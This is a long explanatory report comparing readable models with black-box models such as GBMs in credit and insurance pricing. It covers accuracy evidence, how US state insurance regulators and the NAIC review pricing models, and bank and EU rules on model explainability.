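Rudin argues that readable models can improve accuracy by helping analysts find problems in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Her team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training new models, and their most accurate models used only a few meaningful variables. But a developer can then train a GBM on the corrected data, so this is a stronger argument for building a readable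 model than for deploying one.

### Additive models against neural networks

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) is the broadest recent review. It covers 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on a total of 430 real datasets. In these papers, researchers judged the neural network better on 27% of the datasets, the GAM better on 19%, and the two equal on 9%. They gave no clear verdict on the rest, often because they were mainly interested in a third model.

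The reviewers therefore analysed the scores themselves and found that neither networks nor GAMs consistently did better on AUC or on the two most common measures for numerical outcomes. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a borrower who defaulted, above a random negative one. Networks once had a slight advantage on AUC in datasets with at least 2,800 cases, and GAMs did better in those with 350 or fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant in recent years.

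This is weaker evidence than it sounds that GAMs and neural networks are equally accurate. In the review's baseline case, a small dataset in 2011, the margin of error is so wide that the GAM's loss (1 − AUC) could be less than 1% of the network's or almost four times as large. Differences between papers also accounted for 97% of the variation in AUC results that the studies' recorded features did not explain. How each research team prepared its data and tuned its models, which few papers reported in detail, may have mattered more than whether it used a GAM or a network.

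Most of the networks were also small. Where papers reported the number of hidden layers, 70% of the datasets had a network with only one. The median dataset had 1,400 cases and seven inputs, far fewer than a large lender would have. The review didn't compare GAMs with boosted trees, and Doohan and colleagues cite studies in which boosted trees beat neural networks on tabular data. A GAM that performs as well as a small network could still perform worse than boosted trees.

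### The TabArena benchmark

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested stronger competitors. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51 that met their standards, each with 500 to 250,000 training cases. According to *Position (2026)*, a paper on the evidence behind claims of record performance, 30 of the tasks have two possible outcomes, 8 have more than two, and 13 require predicting a number. The 16 models included an EBM, a linear model, several boosted-tree programs and neural networks. The researchers tried up to 201 settings for most of the models.

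With the best settings for each model, CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, came first. Combining several tuned versions of each model changed the order, and the top four were then TabM (a neural network), LightGBM (a boosted-tree program), RealMLP (a neural network) and CatBoost, none of which is a readable model.

Tabular foundation models did best on the smaller datasets. These are neural networks, trained in advance, that can make predictions for a new dataset from its examples, often without further tuning. One of them, TabPFNv2, led on the 33 datasets small enough for it, with at most 10,000 training cases and 500 variables. This poses a problem for Rudin's argument, because noise should give simple models their best chance on small datasets.

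The size of the accuracy loss is harder to judge because TabArena ranks models by Elo rating. A 400-point lead means a model should win about 10 in 11 comparisons. But a model that loses by a tiny amount on every dataset gets the same rating as one that loses badly on every dataset, so a regulator can't use the ratings to work out how many wrong decisions a model would make.

The benchmark also doesn't quite test Rudin's claim, which is about carefully prepared data. Erickson and colleagues used the variables as they found them, and say that creating better ones could change the ranking. They left out tasks in which time matters, such as lending, where a model trained on past loans has to predict future ones and the economy may change in between. Some of the researchers develop models that they ranked, including RealMLP and TabPFNv2, and they declare this. They intended the leaderboard to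 change as new models appear, so the 2025 ranking may become outdated.

### Car insurance

*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2025) gives error figures for an industry that regulators supervise closely. Krúpová and her colleagues trained ten models to predict claim size, using accidental-damage claims from 2012 to 2021. The table shows the error of five of these models on new claims, measured by deviance (lower is better). The first row shows the error from predicting the average claim for everyone.

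| Model | Readable? | Deviance |
|---|---|---|
| Average claim for everyone | Yes | 0.8029 |
| Neural additive model | Yes | 0.7447 |
| GLM | Yes | 0.7364 |
| EBM without pair terms | Yes | 0.7356 |
| XGBoost, a boosted-tree program | No | 0.7332 |
| EBM with pair terms | Yes | 0.7318 |

The EBM with pair terms had the lowest error of all ten models, but it improved on the average by only 9%, and the GLM achieved about 94% of that improvement. Most of the variation in claim size seems to come from things insurers don't record or can't know in advance. Rudin would expect simple models to do well on noisy problems like this.

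In one of the paper's statistical tests, XGBoost was significantly more accurate than the EBM without pair terms but did not differ significantly from the EBM with them. Another test favours the simpler EBM over XGBoost, which is hard to reconcile with the error figures. Krúpová and colleagues found that XGBoost used combinations of up to eight variables in its prediction for one policyholder. Its average error was still no lower than that of the EBM, which combined at most two.

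The researchers used the EBM's curves to decide which variables to include in the GLM and how to divide them into groups, so an analyst working without an EBM might have produced a worse GLM. The neural additive model has the same form as an EBM but learns its curves with neural networks, and it had the highest error of the ten models. A readable model can therefore do badly because of how its developer trained it, even if its form suits the data.

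### The loss depends on the type of model

An EBM and a short decision tree are both readable, but they leave out different things. A tree of depth four checks at most four variables for each applicant. If the lender records 30 variables, at least 26 are unused in each decision, whereas an EBM can use all 30 for every applicant.

Suppose risk depends on 30 unrelated yes-or-no facts, all equally common and each adding the same amount to the log-odds. A tree of depth four could account for only 4/30, or 13%, of the variation in the log-odds, while an additive model could account for all of it. The tree does better when risk depends on a combination of a few facts, such as a mismatch between loan type and income type. It can describe that pattern exactly with four leaves, but an additive model needs a pair term.

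A single decision tree can give up a lot of accuracy. In Craven and Shavlik's heart disease task, the ordinary C4.5 tree was 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the neural network, but the TREPAN tree was only 2.7 points behind. About four-fifths of C4.5's loss therefore came from how it grew its tree, and only the remaining fifth might have been unavoidable for a readable tree.

Constraints can also reduce accuracy. Kumar's EBM lost almost ten points when its shaking curve could only rise. Both versions were readable, so the loss came from the constraint, which engineers considered necessary for safety. A fair comparison would apply the same constraint to a GBM.

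### What half a percentage point means

Suppose the lender decides a million applications a year. Its GBM is wrong on 12% of them, and a readable replacement would be wrong on 12.5%, which is 5,000 more mistakes a year. Some of these would be loans to people who default, which cost the lender money, and others would be refusals of people who would have repaid.

The change would affect far more than 5,000 people. If the two models disagree about 4% of applicants, 40,000 people would get a different decision. The GBM would be right about 22,500 of them and the replacement about 17,500. Near-best models can disagree more than this. Semenova and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average disagreement between such models, which is about 23% of cases when the best error rate is 12% and the margin is half a point. Even if two models are equally accurate, replacing one with the other can change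 who gets a loan.

A difference in AUC is harder to convert into a number of mistakes. If AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.79, then out of every hundred pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model ranks one fewer pair correctly. If the predicted risk of default for both people in a pair is far above the lender's 10% limit, the lender refuses both, whatever their order. The same fall in AUC could therefore change thousands of decisions or almost none.

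### Larger losses behind a small average

The 5,000 extra mistakes may not be spread evenly. If all of them fell on a group that makes up 2% of applicants, or 20,000 people, the error rate in that group would rise by 25 percentage points, but the overall error rate would still rise by only half a point.

When the event being predicted is rare, models with similar error rates can differ even more in how many cases they miss. Suppose 1,000 of a million applications are fraudulent. One model catches 800 of them and another catches 400, and each wrongly flags 1,000 honest applicants. Their error rates are 0.12% and 0.16%, but the second model misses three times as many frauds.

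Some readable models are especially likely to do badly on small groups. CORELS, for example, penalizes each rule, so its lists can't include a separate rule for a very small group. Krúpová and colleagues argue that an EBM, by contrast, picks up the effects of rare values because it treats each narrow range of a variable separately, whereas other machine learning methods tend to smooth such effects away. An EBM could therefore be more accurate for a small group than a GBM.

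Noise can also differ between groups. Suppose the lender can predict defaults well among salaried applicants but not among the self-employed. A complex model might be more accurate than a simple one for salaried applicants but no more accurate for the self-employed. If most applicants are self-employed, the average gain in accuracy will be small, and a reviewer who sees only the average may conclude that the simple model is good enough for everyone.

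The car insurance results also depend on which predictions matter. The EBM with pair terms had the lowest average error, but when Krúpová and colleagues compared the models at different thresholds for the predicted claim, XGBoost did better over a large part of the range. An insurer that mainly wanted to identify claims above a certain size might therefore choose XGBoost.

Finding such differences takes a lot of data. Suppose two models disagree on 4% of cases and a reviewer tests both on the same 10,000 applicants. At 95% confidence, the margin of error for the difference in their error rates is about 0.4 percentage points, so she could barely detect a loss of half a point. For a group of 200 applicants, the margin is about 2.8 points. With 1,400 cases, the median size in the review of GAMs and neural networks, it would be about one point even if researchers used every case for testing.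 If two models tied on a dataset of that size, one could still make 10,000 more mistakes than the other in a million decisions.

A regulator will therefore learn more from comparing an interpretable model with a black box on the lender's own data than from a published average. Neither side of the debate objects to training a black box for this purpose. Rudin considers black boxes useful for finding out how accurate a model can be. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggested insurers could use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models.

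Rudin also proposes requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A lender that wants to keep its GBM has little reason to try hard with readable methods, and could meet the requirement with a quick CART tree. Rudin objects to comparisons between the 1984 version of CART and a modern neural network. The regulator could ask the lender to include an EBM with pair terms and an optimised tree, to put as much effort into tuning them as it put into the GBM, and to report errors separately for each group large enough to measure.

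## How do insurance regulators review a whole pricing model?

US state insurance departments probably have more practice than any other regulators at reviewing whole predictive models. An insurer that wants to use a model to price car or home insurance usually has to file an explanation of it with the state, and officials then judge how the model will treat every customer. Most of these models are generalized linear models (GLMs), but some insurers now file gradient boosting machines (GBMs), for which officials receive a very different kind of evidence.

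### The legal test

State laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Broadly, a rate is excessive if it is too high for the coverage it buys, and inadequate if it is too low to pay the expected claims. At a meeting recorded in the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (2025), Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania's insurance department said unfair discrimination means that two customers with the same risk profile pay different rates for the same coverage. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada added that the wording of the test dates from 1971, when insurers got most of their information directly from the customer.

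States differ in when they apply the test. In a prior-approval state, an insurer can't charge new rates until the department approves them. In a file-and-use state, it only has to file them before using them, and in a use-and-file state, it can file them afterwards. Other states let insurers change rates within set limits without approval, or require no filing at all. A department may therefore not examine a model until it is already setting prices.

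In most states, insurers submit their filings through the System for Electronic Rate and Form Filing (SERFF). Each state's insurance department can see only the filings for its own state, so two departments may review the same model without knowing it.

### Technical reviews without a verdict

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), to which the heads of the state departments belong, writes guidance and lends expertise but has no power to approve rates. Its *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a white paper on best practice, acknowledges that many departments have no actuary of their own or little money to hire one.

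Under an agreement that the NAIC drafted in 2019, a state can ask the association's staff to review a model free of charge. The staff send the state a confidential report and add it to a database that officials in other participating states can search. According to a draft of the NAIC's Model Review Manual (2025), the staff don't recommend accepting or rejecting a model or any of its variables, or write the objections that a state sends to an insurer. They also don't test whether variables are correlated with unlawful characteristics, or whether the model has unequal effects on protected groups. The NAIC leaves those tests to the states, including those that asked for help because they lacked expertise.

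The white paper ranks the information a reviewer might request in four levels. Reviewers need Level 1 items to begin a review and Level 2 items to continue it for all but the most basic models. They ask for Level 3 items if they still have concerns, and for Level 4 items if those concerns are serious. The 2020 list covers GLMs, and the NAIC later added separate lists for tree ensembles and GAMs.

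### A GLM filing contains the model

For a GLM, the NAIC advises reviewers to obtain every coefficient needed to calculate the result for any real or hypothetical customer. Pricing GLMs usually add their coefficients on a logarithmic scale, so each coefficient becomes a factor that multiplies the premium. Suppose the base premium is $800. A coefficient of 0.588 for drivers under 25 gives a factor of e^0.588, or 1.80, and a coefficient of −0.105 for an anti-theft device gives 0.90. A 22-year-old with the device pays $800 × 1.80 × 0.90 = $1,296. If the model has no term that combines age with another variable, the reviewer also knows that being under 25 raises any driver's premium by 80%.

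Insurers don't always charge what the model indicates. The NAIC's revised checklists, published alongside its *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025), therefore request a spreadsheet of the current, indicated and proposed factors, with differences of more than 10% highlighted. If the model indicated a factor of 1.80 for drivers under 25 and the insurer proposed 2.00, the spreadsheet would highlight the 11% difference.

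Reviewers catch faults by reading factors. Some insurers assign a factor to customers whose data are "unknown". McKenney told the NAIC meeting that data could be unknown because a vendor's system was down or somebody had misspelled a name. In one Pennsylvania filing, the rate for an unknown territory was more than 1,000% higher than the rate for a known one. The department had to raise the matter three times before the insurer removed the higher rate. A factor of 1.00 for "unknown" can also be a hidden surcharge. If the average customer's factor for that variable is 0.90, a customer with a factor of 1.00 pays 11% more than average.

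The reviewer also receives tests of statistical significance for each variable. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one in the data if the variable had no effect. The NAIC advises reviewers to question variables with p-values above 5%, although an insurer may have a good business reason to keep one.

A low p-value is weaker evidence if the insurer tried many variables. Among 1,000 variables with no predictive value, about one will have a p-value below 0.001 by chance. The reviewer can't allow for this unless she knows how many variables the insurer rejected. The white paper puts the list of rejected variables at Level 4, so she may never see it.

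A pricing model can look accurate overall and still include variables that don't belong in it. In *Non-GLM Model Documentation*, NAIC reviewers Kloese, Yu and Perez (2024) added 100 columns of random numbers to the data for a GLM, and seven of them had p-values below 5%. They then built a model that included the two random columns with the lowest p-values. A chart of its predicted and actual results for each tenth of the records still looked reasonable, so a reviewer who relied on overall accuracy alone would have approved both random columns.

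### A GAM filing contains curves

Each curve in a GAM may have many coefficients that mean little individually, so the NAIC's *Appendix B-GAM* (2023) directs reviewers to a plot of each curve with its confidence limits. The reviewer considers whether the shape makes sense and whether the curve becomes erratic at the ends, where there are few customers.

The reviewer also applies what the NAIC calls the horizontal line test. If she can draw a horizontal line across the whole plot without leaving the confidence limits, the data don't clearly show that the variable makes any difference. Software usually gives only approximate p-values for these curves, and they tend to be too low, so the NAIC suggests that a reviewer who normally uses a 5% threshold might use 3% instead.

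A reviewer can also check for concurvity, which means that one curve closely follows a combination of the others. When concurvity is high, the model can divide an effect between several variables in many ways, so the reviewer shouldn't draw strong conclusions from any single curve. Kloese and colleagues suggest that a worst-case value above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, is too high.

The NAIC wrote this appendix mainly for spline curves. Other kinds of GAM may not produce p-values, so the NAIC advises reviewers to ask how the insurer judged significance. A reviewer could ask the same question about an EBM, whose curves come from small trees.

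### A tree-ensemble filing describes the model

For a random forest or a GBM, there is no short table of coefficients to request. The NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) starts with the settings that the insurer used to build the model, all of them Level 1:

- the number of trees, and why the insurer stopped there
- the maximum depth of each tree, with eight or more levels considered "extremely high"
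- the share of records that the program sampled for each tree, and the number of variables it considered at each split
- the minimum amount of data in each leaf
- for a GBM, the learning rate, which controls how much each tree can change the prediction and is commonly 0.20 or less

These settings help the reviewer judge whether the model has overfitted, or learned chance patterns in the past data. If the error on new data stops falling after 300 trees, she can ask why the model has 800. But the settings don't let her work out what any driver will pay. The invented lender's GBM, with its trees of depth four, would comfortably pass the depth check even though it has a rule about part-time workers who have recently moved.

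The reviewer learns about the model's behaviour mainly from plots. For every variable, the insurer should provide at least one plot showing how the prediction changes with it, and a rational explanation of the relationship. The explanation has to be plausible, but it doesn't have to prove causation. It is a Level 3 item for GLMs and GAMs and a Level 1 item for tree ensembles. NAMIC, a trade association for mutual insurers, objected to this kind of request in the 2025 GLM checklist because explanations can be subjective. NAIC staff disagreed in comments on the draft and kept the request.

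Importance plots rank the variables by how much they contribute to the predictions. They partly replace p-values, which a tree ensemble doesn't have. A reviewer can look first at the top variables, because they affect premiums most, and then ask why the insurer needs the bottom ones. The ranking depends on how the insurer calculates importance. A variable can also rank low because it overlaps with another one or because it affects the predictions for only a few people.

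Finally, the insurer should supply 5 to 10 sample records with the model's output for each, and enough documentation to reproduce the rate for any customer. The NAIC accepts diagrams of all the trees, the same trees written as if-then rules, or a table of every possible combination of inputs. A table for 30 yes-or-no variables would need more than a billion rows.

This is how the evidence compares:

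| | GLM | GAM | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main description of the model | Table of coefficients | Coefficients and curves | Settings and plots |
| Evidence that a variable matters | p-values | Approximate p-values and the horizontal line test | Importance plots |
| Reason for each variable's effect | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 1 |
| What the reviewer needs to calculate any result | The coefficients | The coefficients and curves | Every tree |

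### What the plots can hide

A GAM curve and a plot for a GBM can look identical, but the GAM curve is part of the model, and the insurer uses it to calculate every premium. The GBM plot summarises the combined effect of hundreds of trees, which may treat two customers differently even if they have the same value for the plotted variable.

An insurer's GBM could therefore hide a rule like the invented lender's. Suppose it adds $500 a year for renters who moved within the past year, and neither renting nor moving otherwise affects the price. If 20% of customers rent, 10% moved recently and the two facts are unrelated, the partial dependence plots show increases of only $50 for renting and $100 for moving. The insurer could give a plausible reason for each, and the reviewer would not see that one customer in 50 pays $500 more. In a GLM, this surcharge would have its own row in the table.

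The NAIC lets the insurer choose between several types of plot, and here the choice affects what the reviewer can notice. A SHAP plot with one dot per customer would put most renters at $20 and a tenth of them at $220. Seeing that gap, the reviewer would know to ask why renting costs some people so much more than others, though she couldn't tell from the plot that the cause was a recent move.

The NAIC also warns that partial dependence plots assume a variable is independent of the others. The point for age 17, for example, includes predictions for 17-year-olds with 30 years of driving history. The GBM's training data contains no such people, so its predictions for them could be almost anything. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots reduce this problem by measuring how predictions change when the variable changes slightly, using only customers who are already close to each value. ALE plots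 also show averages, so they could miss the renters' surcharge too.

The sample records are unlikely to fill this gap. A random sample of 10 customers would have an 82% chance of including no one who paid the surcharge. The records are meant to show that the documentation works, and the insurer can pick ones that are easy to follow.

Full documentation would give the reviewer the model itself, and someone could turn the rules back into a program and query it. In 2022, the NAIC put this documentation at Level 1. Its October 2025 checklist for tree ensembles lists it among items that reviewers only sometimes need. The essential list includes a diagram of just the first tree in each model. In a GBM, that tree is only a starting point, because each later tree corrects the errors of those before it. Kloese and colleagues warn that these corrections can look counterintuitive on their own.

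The APCIA, a trade association for home, car and business insurers, argued that nobody had explained how the NAIC would use a list of every tree, and that the list might add no insight. This is a fair objection to printing thousands of branches for a person to read, but a weak one if the trees are supplied in a form that a computer can run. Kloese and colleagues say that reviewers can check individual predictions against the trees, but that auditing the predictions for all of an insurer's customers would be extremely difficult. A working copy of the model would remove much of that difficulty.

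The 2022 appendix mentions a spreadsheet or similar tool that calculates the premium for any customer. A reviewer could use it to change one input at a time, or to collect enough premiums to fit a surrogate. But the tool is a Level 3 item, so she would normally request it only if she had a concern after reviewing the plots. She may also lack some of the inputs, such as credit records or data from a device that tracks driving.

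### Why insurers want to file GBMs

In *Bringing Innovation to Pricing for Changing Vehicle Features and Volatile Values*, Ellingsworth reports the case that two actuaries made at an industry seminar. Donald Hendriks of CARFAX, which sells vehicle data, and Joe Griffin of the consulting firm Pinnacle had helped develop a GBM that scores vehicles by their features and value. Hendriks showed the window sticker of a Ford F-150 truck that cost $70,590 with its optional equipment, compared with $50,220 for the basic version. An insurer that priced the policy on the basic version would miss about $20,000 of value.

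The truck example alone doesn't justify a GBM, since an insurer could include the full price in a GLM. A better argument is that manufacturers fit different safety technology to different models in different years, and its effect on claims may depend on the vehicle. Hendriks and Griffin said that a GLM is too simple to capture these combinations, and showed that their GBM was much better at separating high-risk vehicles from low-risk ones. Ellingsworth gives no error figures, and CARFAX has a commercial interest in the result. In the car-insurance study by Krúpová and colleagues, an EBM limited to pairs of variables had a slightly lower average error than a boosted-tree model. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask an insurer to try such an EBM before filing a GBM.

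Hendriks also said that filing a GBM was new and that he and his colleagues were "overcoming skepticism" among regulators. There seems to be no public count of how many GBMs insurers have filed or states have approved. The NAIC's review reports are confidential, and it doesn't disclose which states have signed up for its reviews.

Some states' forms are still written as if the model were a GLM. The Arizona Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions' *Predictive Modeling Checklist*, dated February 2024, covers GLMs, GBMs, single trees and random forests in one list. The items to submit include coefficients and p-values, which a GBM doesn't have. An insurer could leave those items out as inapplicable, but the form has no items for the number or depth of the trees.

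### Longer filings and limited reviewers

The supporting documents for an older GLM were about 70 pages long, according to Ellingsworth. The package for the CARFAX model has about 500 pages, including a main document of 270 pages and some 200 pages of backup material. This is only one vendor's filing, but a small department would struggle to read many like it. Even with the extra pages, the reviewer gets a less complete view of the model than a GLM's table would give.

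The NAIC's staff can take on only some of this work. The June 2025 draft of the Model Review Manual proposed these limits:

- Each state could request initial reviews of two models a month.
- The staff would review models only from the 20 largest insurance groups and from vendors licensed or operating in at least 10 states, with occasional exceptions for innovative models or new products.
- At least four places a month would go to states that must respond to a filing within a short legal deadline, often 30 days.
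- For each initial review, the staff would reserve two more places to check the insurer's answers to the state's objections.

A single model could therefore take up three places in the queue. The APCIA objected that size is a poor guide to risk, because large insurers can afford skilled modellers, while small insurers may use models they don't fully understand. NAMIC reported that its members generally found NAIC reviews slower than the states' own, and urged the states to rebuild their staffs. Allstate, a large insurer, asked the NAIC to tell companies when it was reviewing their models and to share its reports with them.

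### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The task force adopted a revised manual on 4 November 2025. The June draft had a checklist only for GLMs, and the revision added checklists for tree ensembles, neural networks and penalised regression, under which the NAIC includes GAMs. The APCIA had warned that regulators might find a neural network's internal numbers even less meaningful than a list of trees.

The NAIC is also developing questions for regulators to ask, outside rate filings, about insurers' use of AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) describes the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which 12 states were testing in August 2026. Examiners use it to collect information about an AI system's purpose and data, either during a scheduled examination or in a separate inquiry. It isn't a certificate, a rating or a new law. The NAIC planned to revise it after the trial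 and consider adopting it at its autumn meeting. The supplement covers more than pricing, and its drafters agreed in January to count any model that supports or automates decisions about consumers as having a direct impact on them (NOLHGA, 2026).

Another NAIC group is working on oversight of models that insurers buy from vendors. Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reports a proposal to make certain vendors register with regulators if insurers use their data or models in ways that directly affect consumers. The group was considering narrower requirements after insurers and vendors commented on the draft. Registration could help a reviewer see the GBM behind a score such as CARFAX's when an insurer uses the score as an input to a GLM.

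## Do any rules require a readable model?

None of the main rules for banks, insurers or high-risk AI in the European Union requires a developer to use a readable model. Like the NAIC's checklists, they let a company choose its type of model and then call for suitable evidence about it. This is partly because financial authorities generally don't set different rules for different technologies, as Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regulating AI in the financial sector*. Some of the rules would still make it harder for the invented lender to keep its GBM, and one proposal would forbid the GBM if a readable model predicted defaults equally well.

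### The US banking guidance

On 17 April 2026, the federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that US banks had followed since 2011. The new guidance, SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it. They can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it breaks the law or becomes unsafe.

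Validators are supposed to check whether a model is conceptually sound, including its design, assumptions and choice of data. With a GLM, they can often examine the theory behind each term. For models where this is less practical, SR 26-2 accepts "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models, but doesn't define those measures. The lender could presumably submit SHAP values, partial dependence plots or a surrogate, any of which could miss the part-time rule in its model. A comparison with an EBM might do better. If the EBM had no pair term for part-time work and recent moves, the two models' predictions would differ most for the applicants the rule affects, and a validator could look for what those applicants had in common.

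The change also removed an older and more explicit test. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) withdrew a 2021 handbook for its examiners on the same day. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the handbook required someone to decide whether a model that was hard to evaluate was explainable enough for its use. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out because it is new and changing fast.

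### Are learned rules exempt?

SR 26-2 also leaves out "deterministic rule-based processes" if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies their design or use. A process is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. This exclusion doesn't cover a rule list whose design or use relies on such theory.

If a compliance officer writes a rule that refuses anyone under 18 because the law requires it, that rule is exempt. A rule list that CORELS has learned from past loans is just as deterministic when it runs, but the exemption doesn't cover it because a statistical method chose its rules. Nor does it cover a learned decision tree or a surrogate tree fitted to a GBM. Some rules that people write aren't exempt either, such as a limit on repayments as a share of income, if it rests on an economic theory of what borrowers can afford.

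A bank has better arguments for leaving out a very short learned list. SR 26-2 defines a model as a "complex quantitative method" that produces quantitative estimates, but it sets no threshold for complexity. The bank could argue that a list of three rules isn't complex, or that an output of "approve" isn't a quantitative estimate. It could also argue that a points score is simple arithmetic, which SR 26-2 also excludes, although statistical fitting produced both the points and the table that converts them into a risk.

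Banks should still validate a model that is easy to read or falls outside SR 26-2. Anyone can read a three-rule list, but its rules may come from flawed data or treat a small group badly. For tools outside SR 26-2, the agencies still expect a bank's own risk management to determine the controls.

### Models that set a bank's capital

Supervisors have gone further with models that help determine how much capital a bank needs. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank uses its own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default. A model that understates this risk lowers the bank's capital requirement, which saves it money but leaves it less able to survive a crisis.

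The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned of this problem when it first proposed the approach. In a 2001 document that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote, it said that a "black box" that bank staff don't understand well gives no confidence in the ratings. The warning is about the staff's understanding rather than a type of model, so it would also apply to a simple score that a bank bought from a vendor and never examined.

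The European Banking Authority (EBA), in *Machine learning for IRB models* (2023), comes closer to preferring readable models. It recommends that banks avoid:

- too many inputs, or inputs that add no significant predictive information
- unstructured data, such as free text, if conventional data would predict about as well
- overly complex methods if simpler ones give similar results

A bank that wants extra complexity should therefore be able to show a significant improvement in prediction, though the EBA doesn't say how large. If the bank uses a complex model, the EBA recommends that it measure how each input affects the output while the others stay the same, rank the inputs by their overall weight, and check that each effect makes economic sense. The bank should then summarise the results for everyone who uses the model. These checks could still miss the lender's part-time rule, because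 the bank would study one input at a time.

EU law adds requirements that are easier to meet with a readable model. A bank's estimates have to be plausible and intuitive, and its staff have to complement the model with their own judgement. An employee who wants to override a rating has to know what the model already takes into account. She can look this up in a GLM, but has to rely on a post hoc explanation for a GBM.

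The EBA received only 14 responses to its consultation, so they are weak evidence of what banks do. Some respondents used random forests and boosted trees to choose a model's inputs or to build challengers, rival models used to test the main one. Most banks still used some form of regression for the capital calculation. A bank can thus use a black box to find patterns without relying on it for the final number.

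The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. It expects these models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. The consultancy Management Solutions lists some of the details in *Tecnical note on the Revised guide to internal models (EGIM)* (2025). Validators have to challenge whether the complexity is justified. Banks have to reassess their explanation tools at least once a year and document the limitations of any tool that is itself a model, such as a surrogate. They also have to record information such as the order of the training data so that someone else can rebuild the model.

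A bank can't easily avoid this scrutiny by showing its supervisor a readable model while using a GBM for customers. EU rules require a bank's internal ratings to play an essential role in credit approval. The EBA notes that supervisors could interpret this as requiring one rating per borrower.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest two possible safeguards for complex capital models, which are limiting them to certain exposures or setting a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a model can reduce a bank's requirement below the result of a standard formula. Supervisors calculate required capital from a bank's risk-weighted assets. Suppose these are £800 million under the standard formula and £480 million under the bank's GBM. The ordinary Basel floor, once fully phased in, is 72.5% of the standard figure, so the bank would have to use £580 million. With a stricter floor of 90%,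 it would have to use £720 million. At a capital ratio of 8%, the bank would need £38.4 million of capital with no floor, £46.4 million with the ordinary floor and £57.6 million with the stricter one.

The floor limits the harm from an undetected fault, so it is a sensible safeguard for a total such as capital. But it wouldn't help the part-time workers whom the hypothetical lender refuses.

For important decisions more generally, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could require inherently interpretable models, or at least sufficiently informative explanations of black boxes. Regulators might also require developers to show how much a complex model improves on simpler ones when the inputs change substantially. A model that fell slightly short of the standard for explanations could get a waiver if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better". The company would then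 have to test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs and be ready to switch it off quickly. None of these proposals is an existing rule.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Three of its articles set out what a lender in the EU would have to explain.

Article 11 requires the provider, usually the developer, to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market. The documentation must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system optimises and the relevance of its parameters. The invented lender could supply all this for its 800-tree GBM. An official would know how the lender built the model, but still couldn't read what it does to part-time workers who have recently moved.

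Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider has to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output. A loan officer might be able to interpret and use a 12% default probability without understanding the whole model, if she knows what the figure means, when it is unreliable and which inputs raised it.

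Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation is local, so a refused applicant could learn that part-time work and a recent move counted against her without anyone finding out that the same combination affects one applicant in 50.

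None of these articles names a type of model. They may favour readable ones indirectly, since a lender with a short decision tree can show an applicant the exact path that led to her refusal, while a lender with a GBM has to defend the accuracy of a separate explanation method. But readable models aren't exempt. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so an expert's checklist falls outside the Act. If a lender used a learned rule list to assess applicants, and the list counted as an AI system, it would be subject to the same high-risk requirements as a GBM.

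The preamble also says that systems for calculating banks' and insurers' capital aren't high-risk, which the EBA had asked to have clarified. The Act could still affect a capital model that a bank also uses to approve loans.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lenders therefore have more time to prepare than they expected, and how much transparency is "sufficient" under Article 13 remains largely untested.

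### Insurance supervisors and Canada

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), whose members come from more than 200 jurisdictions, published its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* in 2025. As summarized by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the paper says supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of AI systems meaningfully, especially where the systems materially affect consumers or the insurer's solvency. It also says insurers could consider simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations.

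All the common explanation tools have limitations, so this advice could apply to almost any GBM that sets premiums. But the IAIS only suggests that insurers consider a simpler model. Insurers that can't adequately explain a very complex system can add other controls, such as human oversight and better data management. Asia Insurance Review's *IAIS releases final version of its application paper* (2025) reports that the IAIS proposed no new standards.

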